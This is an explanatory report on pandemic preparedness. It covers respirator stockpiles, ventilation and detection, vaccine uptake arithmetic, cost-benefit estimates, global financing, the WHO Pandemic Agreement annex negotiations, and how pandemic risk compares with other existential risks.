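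The Federation of American Scientists counts about 50 million essential workers in the United States. In 2022 the national stockpile held 540 million disposable N95s, enough to give each of these workers one a day for less than 11 days. Giving each worker a reusable respirator, at $20 to $40 apiece, would cost $1 billion to $2 billion. Federal agencies bought about 2.7 million reusable respirators in 2023 and 2024, according to *The Four Pillars*, enough for about one essential worker in 19. The Center for Health Security's *The Major Role of Reusable Respirators* (2024) recommends building a large stockpile but starting with only 200,000, for about $10 million.

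80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* cites an estimate of $50 billion to stockpile enough respirators for the world's essential workers and maintain them for 20 years. Snyder-Beattie hopes to bring the price down to $10 each, or $10 billion for a billion workers. But he assumes a shelf life of 20 years, while the Federation of American Scientists gives ten years for the mask and five for the filters. Replacing $10 filters three times over 20 years would add $30 per person, so most of the cost would come from maintaining the stockpile.

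### Clean air and early detection

Ventilation, filters and germicidal light have the advantage that a building's owner can install them for everyone inside. *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, recommends that vital workplaces have equipment that cleans the air as much as 2.5 complete air changes an hour would. In a room that already gets one air change an hour, this would lower the steady level of airborne pathogen by about 71 per cent. It would do less to protect people talking face to face.

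Ultraviolet light damages microbes in the air. Rod Escombe and colleagues (2009) piped air from a tuberculosis ward in Lima to guinea pigs, and 35 per cent of the animals became infected, compared with 9.5 per cent when ultraviolet lamps were on in the ward. Trials in people are less consistent. Lamps greatly reduced the spread of measles in some American classrooms in the 1940s, but later trials did not find the same effect, perhaps because children also caught measles outside school. Snyder-Beattie wants more studies of the lamps and does not think anyone could install them everywhere within two years.

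For emergencies, Snyder-Beattie is more interested in glycol vapours, which are used in fog machines. They dry out microbes and damage their membranes. In the 1940s, researchers found that the vapours reduced airborne microbes by up to 10,000-fold in places such as military barracks. Snyder-Beattie expects a reduction of only about 30-fold in ordinary buildings, because fresh air carries the vapour away. He considers the vapours very safe but wants more research on long exposure. Breathing a chemical on official advice would also require trust, perhaps as much as taking a vaccine would.

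Early detection would mean sequencing all the genetic material in sewage or nasal swabs to find pathogens before they make people noticeably ill. *The Four Pillars* sets a target of finding any new pathogen by the time it has infected 0.1 per cent of a population, for less than $100 million a year. If infections double every three days, the pathogen would then infect half the population after nine more doublings, or 27 days. In 2025 Snyder-Beattie expected that by the end of the year the leading American project would only be able to detect a pathogen once it had infected 1 per cent, which would leave 17 days before half the population was infected. Finding a pathogen at a tenth of the prevalence takes roughly ten times as much sequencing. 80,000 Hours reports that the 2026 US federal budget funds a national detection system and that Britain is testing one based on hospital laboratories.

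### Why these defences still need trust

Officials can sample sewage without the public's cooperation, but they need it to act on the result. They might have to ask people to wear respirators or stay at home because of a pathogen that had not yet visibly harmed anyone. People who distrust the officials would have little other reason to believe the warning.

A trial in Bangladesh shows how much effort it can take to get people to wear masks. Jason Abaluck and colleagues (2022) studied 600 villages with about 340,000 adults. In half of the villages they gave out free masks, recruited local leaders to wear them and sent people to remind passers-by. Proper mask-wearing rose from 13 to 42 per cent, and confirmed symptomatic COVID-19 fell by about 9 per cent. The fall was small because the masks were simple and most people still went without, so the trial is little guide to how well respirators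 would work if everyone wore them.

*The Four Pillars* assumes that people would be motivated to wear respirators properly if infection meant certain death. That is plausible, but a disease could kill a tenth of humanity while four out of five infected people survived, and some people would risk infection, especially if they were young or thought officials were exaggerating. Patel and colleagues likewise assume wide public compliance, to test whether the equipment could be adequate at all. Their results therefore show what physical defences might achieve rather than what they probably would.

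Snyder-Beattie also acknowledges that much of the plan has yet to be tested outside the laboratory, and that an attacker might combine a pathogen with nuclear or cyber attacks that disrupt supplies and power. Respirators would be easier to stockpile before a war than to make during one.

### When hesitancy decides the outcome

The effects of vaccines and other defences multiply. If a vaccine cuts transmission by a share *e*, a share *u* of people take it and other measures leave a share *c* of normal exposure, then:

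effective reproduction number = R0 × (1 − e × u) × c

If a disease has an R0 of 5, a vaccine cuts transmission by 80 per cent and 75 per cent of people take it, each case infects an average of 5 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.75) = 2 others under normal contacts. New infections then double each round. Halving contacts or exposure lowers the average to 1, and the outbreak stops growing. The table varies uptake and vaccine quality, assuming people mix at random and there are enough doses.

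| Vaccine cuts transmission by | 50% uptake | 75% uptake | 90% uptake | Uptake needed to reach 1 | Uptake needed if exposure halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.6 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 84% | 63% |
| 80% | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 100% | 75% |
| 50% | 3.8 | 3.1 | 2.8 | Impossible | Impossible |

Hesitancy affects spread most when the vaccine is effective and other measures have already reduced exposure. Reminders, payments and certificates together might raise uptake from 70 per cent to between 76 and 84 per cent. With the 80 per cent effective vaccine and exposure halved, that would lower the effective reproduction number from 1.1 to between 0.98 and 0.82, so a growing outbreak would start to shrink.

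Persuading everyone to take the 50 per cent vaccine would not be enough to stop the spread. Exposure would also have to fall by 60 per cent, or by 73 per cent if only half of people took the vaccine. If respirators, clean air and isolation cut exposure by more than 80 per cent, the outbreak would shrink even without a vaccine, but distrust could make such a large cut harder to achieve.

Refusal can determine the death toll even when it cannot determine the spread. Suppose that a disease infects 90 per cent of people and kills one in five of them, and that a vaccine prevents 90 per cent of deaths but no infections. If everyone who wants the vaccine gets it before infection:

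share of the population killed = 0.9 × 0.2 × (1 − 0.9 × u)

Without the vaccine, 18 per cent of the population would die. That share would fall to 9.9 per cent at 50 per cent uptake, 5.9 per cent at 75 per cent uptake, and 2.6 per cent at 95 per cent uptake.

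## What pandemic preparedness costs and what it returns

Governments would have to pay for vaccine factories, respirators and early detection in years without a pandemic, and most years will be like that. Economists judge whether the spending is worthwhile by comparing it with the average loss it would prevent:

net return per year = expected yearly loss × share of the loss prevented − yearly cost

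The expected yearly loss from pandemics is the cost of each possible pandemic multiplied by its yearly probability, summed over all of them. If pandemics cost the world an average of $400 billion a year, a programme that prevented 5 per cent of the loss would save $20 billion a year. Researchers can estimate the loss from past pandemics, with wide error, but they usually have to assume the share that a programme would prevent.

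### The average yearly loss

Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023), in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, estimate about a 1 per cent yearly chance of a pandemic as intense as COVID-19, measured by recorded deaths. They put the yearly chance of a detectable epidemic at 35 per cent, because such epidemics occurred in seven of the last 20 years of the data. They combine this with Marani and colleagues' corrected curve, which gives the chance that an epidemic reaches a given intensity.

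They then estimate three kinds of loss for each intensity. They value each death at $1.3 million, a worldwide average based on what people will pay to reduce small risks. At that value, a typical person would pay $1,300 to avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. For lost economic output, they fit a line to the 1918 influenza, SARS, Ebola, Zika and COVID-19:

yearly output loss (% of world GDP) = 2.09 × intensity^0.46

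Doubling a pandemic's intensity raises the output loss by 38 per cent. Lost schooling is assumed to add a further loss equal to 72 per cent of the output loss, the ratio estimated for COVID-19.

The line is based on only five outbreaks and fits the two worst ones badly. It predicts an annual loss of 1.2 per cent of GDP for COVID-19, when the actual loss was 3.6 per cent, and 4.7 per cent for the 1918 influenza, when the actual loss was 2.0 per cent. These errors matter less because deaths account for 73 per cent of the total loss.

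At present incomes, the expected loss comes to about $427 billion a year. Glennerster and colleagues assume that it will grow by 1.6 per cent a year as people get richer, and they discount future losses by 4 per cent a year, so that a loss counts for less the later it occurs. The value today of all future losses is then:

$427 billion ÷ (0.04 − 0.016) = $17.8 trillion

The headline figure is $712 billion a year, the constant annual loss that would have the same value as the total. With a discount rate of 2 per cent, which is also common, the total would be $107 trillion, or $2.1 trillion a year. This sixfold rise comes entirely from giving more weight to future losses.

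The rarest pandemics matter almost as much. Glennerster and colleagues cap intensity at 17.8 deaths per thousand people a year, the highest estimate for the 1918 influenza, and treat anything worse as if it were only that bad. Their formula gives such an event a chance of about 1 in 1,800 a year. Letting the curve run on to human extinction raises the expected loss from $712 billion to $1.5 trillion a year, and nearly all of the increase is from deaths. (Even this version leaves out future generations, which some other estimates count.)

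The headline figure looks conservative next to other estimates. It implies an average of about 240,000 deaths a year, about a tenth of the 2.5 million a year that Madhav and colleagues expect from respiratory pandemics. At $1.3 million each, 2.5 million deaths would be a loss of more than $3 trillion a year. *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics*, by Glennerster, Che and colleagues, also cites an estimate by Fan, Jamison and Summers of 720,000 deaths and $500 billion a year from influenza alone.

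### The value of building vaccine capacity in advance

It took about two years from the detection of COVID-19 to make enough vaccine for 70 per cent of the world's population. Most of the delay came from expanding production, not from developing or approving the vaccines. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan therefore examine a programme that would build factories and secure supplies before a pandemic, with the aim of vaccinating 70 per cent of people within six months. The programme would cost $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year to maintain.

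The programme adds capacity for 24 billion courses a year, several times the world population, because much of it would turn out to be for the wrong vaccine. The assumption is that 30 per cent of the capacity goes to vaccines that work, another 40 per cent can switch to a successful vaccine (after two months for mRNA and six for other types), and the rest is useless in that pandemic. There is also an assumed 20 per cent chance that no vaccine works.

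Compared with rushing to build factories once a pandemic has begun, investing in advance brings the 70 per cent target forward by about seven months. In present value, it prevents an extra $539 billion of losses in the next major pandemic and costs an extra $35 billion, a net gain of $504 billion. The programme prevents only about 6 per cent of the pandemic's expected $8.4 trillion cost, but the return is high because that cost is so large.

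The table shows how the results change with the main assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Expected yearly loss | Net gain from the programme |
|---|---|---|
| None | $712 billion | $504 billion |
| Pandemics half as likely | $356 billion | $293 billion |
| No cap on intensity short of extinction | $1,486 billion | $1,255 billion |
| Discount rate of 2% | $2,136 billion | $1,045 billion |
| Discount rate of 6% | $582 billion | $328 billion |
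| Vaccines can prevent 30% of the harm, not 50% | $712 billion | $288 billion |

Discounting matters because the benefits of preparedness may be decades away. By their formula, a pandemic at least half as intense as COVID-19 occurs about once every 65 years. A dollar saved 65 years from now is worth 8 cents today at a discount rate of 4 per cent, and 28 cents at 2 per cent.

Vaccine hesitancy affects the calculation only through the last row of the table. Glennerster and colleagues assume that vaccines can prevent at most half of the harm, a figure they took from a 2021 study of COVID-19 vaccine supply by Juan Castillo and colleagues. This allows for refusal, weak vaccines and other measures such as drugs. They also assume that vaccinating 70 per cent of people ends the harm completely, which would not be true of a vaccine that hardly slowed the spread. But the programme's benefits would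 still match its cost if vaccines could prevent only 3 per cent of the harm, so hesitancy would have to be almost universal to make it a waste of money.

A less visible assumption raises the estimated return more. Glennerster and colleagues put the extra cost at only $35 billion because they expect to recover 70 per cent of the cost of the factories by renting them out between pandemics. Yet the world uses only several billion doses of other vaccines in a normal year, so it is hard to see who would rent most of this capacity. If nobody rented the factories, their formula would put the extra cost at about $138 billion. Each dollar would then prevent about $4 of losses instead of $15, which is still a good return.

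A smaller programme would still bring much of the gain. Spending $30 billion upfront yields a net gain of $303 billion, while spending $113 billion yields $705 billion. The first $30 billion therefore returns more per dollar than the remaining $83 billion, and a government that doubted the assumptions could start with the smaller programme.

### What the world would need to spend

The WHO and World Bank's *Analysis of Pandemic Preparedness and Response (PPR) architecture, financing needs* (2022) estimated that low- and middle-income countries and international bodies need $31.1 billion a year for pandemic preparedness. The largest item, at $13.3 billion, is surveillance and early warning. The rest covers health services, emergency supplies, research, public health measures and coordination.

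The shortfall depends on how much governments and donors already spend, which nobody measures well. WHO and the World Bank assumed that governments put 3 per cent of their health budgets into preparedness, and that donors and existing institutions already covered a substantial part of the cost. *How feasible is it to mobilize $31 billion a year* disputes the second assumption because one study found that donors gave only $787 million for preparedness in 2021, during a pandemic.

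| | Yearly need | Shortfall, WHO and World Bank | Donor money needed if existing aid is ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within countries | $26.4 billion | $7.0 billion | $10.8 billion |
| International | $4.7 billion | $3.5 billion | $4.7 billion |
| Total | $31.1 billion | $10.5 billion | $15.5 billion |

The true shortfall is probably above $10.5 billion, although an estimate that ignores existing aid altogether would be too high. WHO and the World Bank's own method would put the shortfall at $12.8 billion if governments spent 1 per cent of their health budgets on preparedness instead of 3. Without help, low-income countries would have to devote an average of 37 per cent of their public health spending to preparedness, leaving less money to treat patients who are ill now.

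Claims about the return on this spending are much weaker than the estimates of its cost. WHO and the World Bank cite a model from Imperial College London in which each dollar spent in the United States brings health gains worth $1,703 and economic gains of $1,102. Their source for the model is a presentation at an online event. They also cite a median return of $14 per dollar, but that figure comes from a review of public health measures in general.

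The G20 High Level Independent Panel's *G20 HLIP Report* argues that a major pandemic costs government budgets 300 times as much as the extra yearly spending the report proposes. The return is lower than 300 to 1 because governments would pay that amount every year. If such a pandemic came once a century, they would pay it a hundred times for each one, so preventing the pandemic entirely would save their budgets three dollars for every dollar spent. Preventing a third of the cost would only break even. The return would be much higher if it also counted lost lives and private incomes.

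Other researchers have studied how to stop pandemics from starting. Aaron Bernstein and colleagues (2022) estimated that it would cost about $20 billion a year to reduce spillover from animals, through measures such as protecting forests, controlling the wildlife trade and monitoring viruses where people meet wild animals. The largest item they considered was $19 billion to close China's wildlife farms. They estimated that prevention would cost less than a twentieth of the value of the lives lost to spillover each year, even if each life were valued at only $107,000. Prevention would therefore pay for itself if it averted one in 20 of those deaths, but nobody has measured whether it would. Unlike vaccination, it does not depend on public acceptance, though farmers and traders would have to cooperate. It would not prevent pandemics caused by laboratory accidents or attacks.

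### Why preparedness scores do not settle the matter

The 177-country study found that countries rated as well prepared did no better against COVID-19. This gives some reason to doubt that spending the $26.4 billion on national systems would help, because WHO and the World Bank based that figure partly on the cost of meeting similar benchmarks. Surveillance is the largest expense, and even the study that defended the scores found only a weak link between real-time surveillance and lower mortality.

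However, the comparison between countries cannot show some of the main benefits. Surveillance is most valuable if it stops an outbreak from spreading abroad, but COVID-19 had spread worldwide by the time researchers could compare death rates. A vaccine developed in one country also saves lives in others, including those with poor scores. No country had the reserve capacity that Glennerster and colleagues propose, so its benefits could not appear in the comparison.

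### Why governments underinvest

A country that pays for preparedness keeps only part of the benefit. If it builds vaccine factories in advance, other countries also gain, because it competes less with them for supplies during a pandemic and can later make doses for them. Each government therefore has a reason to wait for others to pay. Glennerster and colleagues calculate that the United States would still gain $61 billion ($183 per person) by acting alone, and Brazil would gain $15 billion. Free riding explains some underinvestment, but it doesn't explain why these two countries have invested so much less than their own interest would justify.

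Politics may also help explain why governments spend too little on preparedness. Voters notice a well-run emergency response but not an outbreak that never happened. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) compared American election results with spending on natural disasters, and found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief but not for preparedness. They estimated that each dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. Pandemics are rarer than storms and floods, so voters are probably even less likely to reward preparing for them.

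Spending therefore tends to follow a cycle of panic and neglect. Foreign aid for health rose from $22.2 billion in 2019 to $34.0 billion in 2021, largely to fight COVID-19. At their peak, factories made 580 million doses of mRNA vaccine a month. Even at that rate, making two doses for 70 per cent of the world would have taken more than a year and a half. By 2022 companies were reportedly shutting down some of this capacity as demand fell.

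Companies have too little reason to build vaccine capacity before a pandemic. COVID-19 vaccines sold for $6 to $40, while one estimate put the social value of capacity for one more course a year at $5,800 in early 2021. A company that charged anything close to that would face public outrage, and one that expects governments to hold prices down won't build a factory for a pandemic that may be decades away.

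### Advance purchases and pooled funds

An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product if it works, which gives companies a reason to invest. Economists call this pull funding, because the money comes only with success. Push funding, such as a research grant, pays for the work whatever the result. Pull funding suits a well-defined goal, such as a vaccine against Lassa fever, while push funding suits basic research whose uses nobody can specify yet. In their later chapter, Glennerster and colleagues recommend combining the two during a pandemic, with the government paying most of the cost of a new factory and the company profiting only if it delivers vaccine.

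A fixed price per dose gives a vaccine manufacturer no reason to hurry, and an order for doses may only push other countries down the queue. Glennerster and colleagues therefore want governments to pay for production capacity, which shortens the queue for everyone. In 2022 Germany contracted with five manufacturers to keep production ready. But reserve capacity can fail: Emergent BioSolutions, an American company with a similar contract, could not supply the COVID-19 vaccine it had promised because of contamination at its plant. Glennerster and colleagues suggest using reserve plants to make routine vaccines, which would keep staff in practice and equipment in working order.

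Pooled funds let countries share the cost and the risk, but the funds need money early enough to place orders. COVAX could sign contracts only up to the amount of cash it held, and contributions took months to arrive. By then rich countries had placed their orders. According to one study, later contracts account for more than 60 per cent of the delay in deliveries to poorer countries. Glennerster and colleagues propose that development banks arrange loans in advance so that these countries can order vaccines before trials finish. They argue that limited supply held back vaccination more than low demand did in most countries, and that hesitancy was lower in poorer countries than in rich ones.

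### Funding in late 2026

The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, has given preparedness grants to low- and middle-income countries since 2022. WHO (2023) put early pledges to the fund at $2 billion, enough to cover the $10.5 billion yearly shortfall for about ten weeks. Countries requested about eight times as much as the first round of grants could pay. In October 2026, WHO (2026) and its partners presented the fund's first multi-country project in the Western Pacific, which covers 12 countries.

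CEPI, one of the main backers of the 100 Days Mission, is raising money for its next strategy. In September Britain promised it up to £100 million, according to Newsroom America (2026), and backed a World Bank plan for "Day Zero" financing, which would make money available as soon as a pandemic begins. Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries, raised more than $9 billion in June 2025 towards a target of $11.9 billion for 2026 to 2030. The US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr, said the United States would give no more until Gavi had regained the public's trust.

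The United States, which was WHO's largest government funder, has also withdrawn from the organization. The withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026, a year after President Trump gave notice. WHO's members had already cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion.

In August 2025 Kennedy's department began to wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. Kennedy argued that these vaccines do not protect well against upper-airway infections, but their main benefit against COVID-19 was preventing deaths. The sum is small compared with the $60 billion programme, but Glennerster and colleagues expect mRNA factories to switch to a new disease faster than factories that use other technologies. CEPI later agreed to pay up to $54 million towards a trial of Moderna's pandemic influenza vaccine, which the department had stopped supporting.

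Loans are replacing some of the lost aid. Sassmannshausen (2026) reports in *Development Banks To Become 'Major Funding Source' As Aid Recedes* that experts expect development banks to become the main foreign source of money for national health systems. The terms of many of these loans are not public, and critics fear that poor countries will exchange grants for debt. Loans are better suited to a vaccine factory that earns money than to disease surveillance, which produces no income to repay them and mostly benefits other countries. In October the World Bank's *Health Works* (2026) announced support for vaccine manufacturing in Southeast Asia.

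### The Pandemic Agreement

WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a treaty, at the World Health Assembly on 20 May 2025. It is not yet in force. Countries can't sign it until they have agreed an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, and 60 of them must then ratify it before it takes effect.

Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and in return they would get a share of the resulting vaccines, drugs and tests. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO access to 20 per cent of their production in a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. The Ebola outbreak of 2026 showed why such rules matter, since developers had no agreements in place for moving samples across borders.

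Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, reports that in May 2026 the World Health Assembly gave negotiators another year to finish the annex. African countries and the European Union have proposed rival systems that differ on who holds the samples and data and when a company's obligations begin. Negotiators also disagree about whether the annex should contain complete standard contracts or only minimum terms for WHO to use in negotiating with each manufacturer. More than 80 countries, many of them African, had submitted draft contracts by December 2025. Complete contracts would give poorer countries more certainty, because minimum terms would leave more to bargaining, in which those countries may have little power.

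Love (2026) argues in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* that the exchange gives poor countries little leverage, because a company can often get a pathogen or its sequence elsewhere. Tracing which sequence led to which product may also be impractical. Love proposes that governments instead impose the obligations when they authorise or buy a vaccine. This would be easier to enforce, but it would depend on the countries with the largest markets. Those countries have the least to gain from sharing, and one of them is now outside WHO.

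Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) reports one negotiator's fear that further delay could endanger the process. But Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, found some delegations in September content not to rush, given the stakes. After two more weeks of talks in November, countries again committed to finishing the annex in time for the May 2027 assembly, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Even if they succeed, ratification will take longer, so the sharing rules would probably not yet be in force if a pandemic began in the next year or two.

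## How pandemic preparedness compares with other existential-risk priorities

Most of the benefits of preparedness come in pandemics that humanity would survive. Some governments and donors also want to prevent extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation. For that purpose, preparedness competes for funding with work on AI, nuclear war and other threats, and its value depends heavily on how many future people are counted and how likely they are to exist.

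### The cost of a life-year

Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimate what it costs to save one year of life by reducing the risk of extinction:

cost per life-year = C / (N × L × R)

C is the cost of a programme, N the expected number of events in a century, L the life-years lost in each event, and R the share of the risk that the programme removes. They set C at $250 billion, their estimate of what it would cost to keep the world's human and animal health systems up to international standards for a century. L is 10¹⁶ life-years, or 10 billion people for a million years, which is about as long as a typical mammal species lasts. R is 1 per cent. With the 2 per cent chance of extinction from the 2008 Oxford survey, the formula gives:

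$250 billion / (0.02 × 10¹⁶ × 0.01) = $0.125

The survey's estimate of 0.05 per cent for natural pandemics gives $5. The table adds the other two models and two ways of counting fewer future people. The last column is a new calculation that counts only 8 billion people, each with 50 years left to live.

| Source of the probability | All future people | Future discounted by 1 to 5% a year | Only people alive now |
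|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford survey | $0.125 to $5 | $770 to $52,000 | $3,100 to $125,000 |
| Power laws for terrorism and war | $18 to $50 | $110,000 to $500,000 | $450,000 to $1.3 million |
| Laboratory accidents and misuse | $31 to $1,600 | $190,000 to $16 million | $780,000 to $39 million |

Rich countries usually consider a measure worth funding if it costs less than $100,000 per year of healthy life gained. Every estimate is well below that threshold if all future people count, but with discounting, only the estimate based on the survey's probabilities is below it.

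The cost estimates depend most on whether future people are counted, since counting only the living raises each estimate 25,000-fold. They depend almost as much on the choice of probability, because the highest is 12,500 times the lowest. With a 5 per cent discount rate, the cost falls below $100,000 once the risk of extinction exceeds about 1 in 4,000 per century. Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 is well above that threshold, while the superforecasters' estimate of 1 in 10,000 is below it.

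The 1 per cent reduction is also a guess. The World Bank thought better health systems would prevent at least 20 per cent of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie lower this to 1 per cent for extinction risk, because an attacker would probably design the pathogen to defeat such systems. If the true figure were 0.01 per cent, every cost in the table would be 100 times as high.

They conclude that reducing extinction risk is at least 100 times as cost-effective as ordinary biosecurity. However, their comparison stops at attacks that kill 100,000 people and then jumps to extinction, so it leaves out most of the harm from pandemics. Madhav and colleagues expect an average of 2.5 million deaths a year from respiratory pandemics, or 250 million a century. If the same $250 billion prevented a fifth of them, and each victim lost 50 years of life, the cost would be:

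$250 billion / (250 million × 50 × 0.2) = $100 per life-year

If pandemics kill 240,000 people a year, as Glennerster and colleagues' figures imply, the cost would be about $1,000. It would be several times higher if most victims were old, as in COVID-19, but the programme would still be a good buy for a rich country even if it had no effect on the risk of extinction.

### The case from people alive today

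In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2025), Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley make a similar argument for catastrophes in general. They think governments should spend far more on preventing pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, even if future generations do not matter.

Shulman and Thornley start with Ord's estimates for the next century: 10 per cent for an AI catastrophe, 3 per cent for an engineered pandemic and 5 per cent for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a 17 per cent chance of at least one, or about 1.85 per cent per decade. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, out of a world population of fewer than 9 billion. An average American would therefore have about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

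Next they propose a set of measures that they expect to cost less than $400 billion over a decade. For pandemics, the list includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, safer laboratories and monitoring of waste water for new pathogens. They judge that the whole set would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. For the United States alone, the benefit is:

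lives saved on average = 330 million × 0.055% = 181,500

value = 181,500 × $7 million = $1.27 trillion

The $7 million is the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses for a life when it assesses safety rules. Discounting by 7 per cent a year for ten years reduces the total to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About $510 billion of this would go to Americans who are already alive.

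The weakest step is the assumed 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk, which Shulman and Thornley defend only as a low bar. The measures would break even if they lowered the risk by about 0.06 points. That is a thirtieth of the risk Shulman and Thornley assume, but if the chance of a global catastrophe were 2 per cent a century instead of 17, the measures would have to remove almost a third of it. But the calculation ignores lives saved in other countries and in smaller disasters, and smaller disasters account for most of the measurable benefit of preparing for pandemics.

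Shulman and Thornley also warn against basing government policy on the value of distant generations. If extinction counts as an overwhelming loss, almost any sacrifice by people today seems justified to reduce the risk slightly, and voters would reject that. They expect ordinary cost-benefit analysis to reduce the risk nearly as much, because it would already justify the best measures and each further one adds less. Suppose safer research would halve the chance of a large outbreak, and early detection would halve the chance that a large outbreak ends in catastrophe. If the initial risk of catastrophe is 1 per cent, either measure alone removes 0.5 percentage points, but adding the second removes only another 0.25.

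The main exception is a refuge where a few people could survive and later rebuild. It would save hardly anyone alive today, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives it little value. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should fund refuges only to the extent that citizens are willing to pay for humanity's future.

This approach also avoids much of the philosophical dispute over whether the loss of future lives makes extinction worse. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody. Extinction is terrible for the people who die, but people who never exist lose nothing. On the total view, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie's formula assumes, the harm of extinction also includes the loss of all the good lives that would have followed.

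In the Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026), the minister Andrew Leigh favours giving future lives some weight. He finds it hard to believe that additional lives worth living have no value, and points out that people want to be good ancestors. But someone can want to leave a better world to whoever is born without thinking it good that more people are born. Leigh's objection to steep discounting is stronger, because at 5 per cent a year, one life today counts for more than 8 billion lives 500 years from now, even if those people are certain to exist.

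Leigh also describes work by the economist Charles Jones, who calculates that spending 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing AI's existential risk can be worthwhile even with no weight on future generations. In his main version the figure is above 8 per cent. As with pandemics, the results depend on how likely a catastrophe is and how much spending would help.

### How long humanity is likely to last

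In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) accepts the total view but still thinks Millett and Snyder-Beattie's cost estimates are far too low. Their formula assumes that if an engineered pandemic does not destroy humanity, nothing else will for a million years. But many people who worry about pandemics also put the total risk of existential catastrophe at 15 to 20 per cent a century. If the risk stayed at 20 per cent, humanity could expect to last only 1/0.2 = 5 more centuries, instead of the 10,000 that the formula assumes.

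That makes saving a life-year 2,000 times as expensive. The cost becomes $250 to $10,000 based on the survey, and roughly $36,000 to $100,000 based on the power laws. (Thorstad gives the survey's upper figure as $1,000 because his table lists its lower probability as 0.5 per cent instead of 0.05 per cent.) He compares these costs with about $100 per life-year for the best global health charities, which save a life for several thousand dollars.

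His argument has the odd consequence that a high total risk makes work on any single risk less valuable, because something else will probably destroy humanity soon anyway. With a total risk of 1 per cent a century, the expected future would be 100 centuries and the costs would rise only 100-fold.

Defenders of existential-risk work reply that the danger may be temporary. Humanity might get through a few dangerous centuries and then become much safer, for example by learning to control its most powerful technologies. Even a modest chance of this changes the result. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the risk falls to 0.1 per cent a century after this one, and a 90 per cent chance that it stays at 20 per cent. Then:

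expected future = 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 5 = 104.5 centuries

The survey's range falls to between $12 and $480 per life-year. Nearly all of the value now comes from the optimistic case, so the disagreement is about whether to give that case a probability of 10 per cent or something far smaller. Defenders add that if people settle other planets, vastly more people could live in the future than Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume. That strengthens the numerical case but makes it depend even more on small chances of enormous outcomes, which some philosophers think should not dominate a decision.

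Thorstad also doubts that the population will stay at 10 billion. Fertility is below the replacement level in most rich countries. He cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and no more than 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. Thirty billion lives of 75 years come to about 2 × 10¹² life-years, which a steady population of 10 billion would reach in less than five centuries. The descendants of communities that still have large families might eventually reverse the decline, but Thorstad replies that fertility is falling in those communities too. The projection is a reason not to assume a huge future population, but it is weaker evidence that the population will be small, because demographers have no reliable way to predict family size centuries ahead.

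### Whether extinction is a special case

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99 per cent of people with one that kills everyone. He argued that the deaths of the last 1 per cent make a greater difference than the deaths of the first 99, because only extinction prevents all later generations from existing. This assumes that the population would recover from anything short of extinction.

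Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden challenge that assumption in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (2025). They compare catastrophes using a ratio:

long-term value ratio = share of future population lost / share of present population lost

Extinction has a ratio of 1 because it removes all present and future people. A nuclear war that killed half of humanity and destroyed half of all buildings and machines would also have a ratio of 1. Each survivor would be about as rich as before and have no economic reason to have more children, so the population would stay at half of what it would otherwise have been.

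A pandemic kills people but leaves buildings and machines intact, so its long-run effect on population depends on how survivors respond to being richer. If culture determines family size, the population never catches up, and the ratio of long-run to initial population loss is again 1. If scarce land and resources limit family size, survivors have more of both, raise larger families and recover, so the ratio is below 1. In a third model, scarce workers earn higher wages, so they give up more income when they spend time on children. Alexandrie and Eden calculate that the ratio in this model rises above 1 for a pandemic that kills more than about 13 per cent of people. It peaks at just under 2.4 for one that kills 35 per cent, which would leave the population more than 80 per cent smaller in the long run.

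They present this as a possibility, not a forecast, because the model would have to hold for a very long time. Europe's recovery after the Black Death is only weak evidence against this possibility, because food and land limited medieval populations far more than they limit modern ones. The ratio is also a useful guide to priorities only if an extra dollar already saves as many present lives whichever risk it is spent on, which is doubtful because rare disasters are neglected.

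For pandemics, the practical difference is smaller than the theory suggests. A vaccine factory or detection system reduces the risk from moderate, severe and extreme outbreaks, so donors can't fund protection against extinction alone. Alexandrie and Eden's argument still gives a donor who cares about the distant future more reason to fund measures against pandemics that would kill a third of humanity, even if those measures would fail against the very worst ones.

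### Pandemics beside AI, nuclear war, climate change and asteroids

After the US Congress passed a law on global catastrophic risk in 2022, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) at the research organisation RAND assessed the risks from AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. The 2022 tournament provides figures for comparing most of these risks. The table combines figures from Hadshar's summary of the tournament's results with the biorisk and nuclear experts' medians and Ord's estimates. A catastrophe again means the death of at least 10 per cent of humanity.

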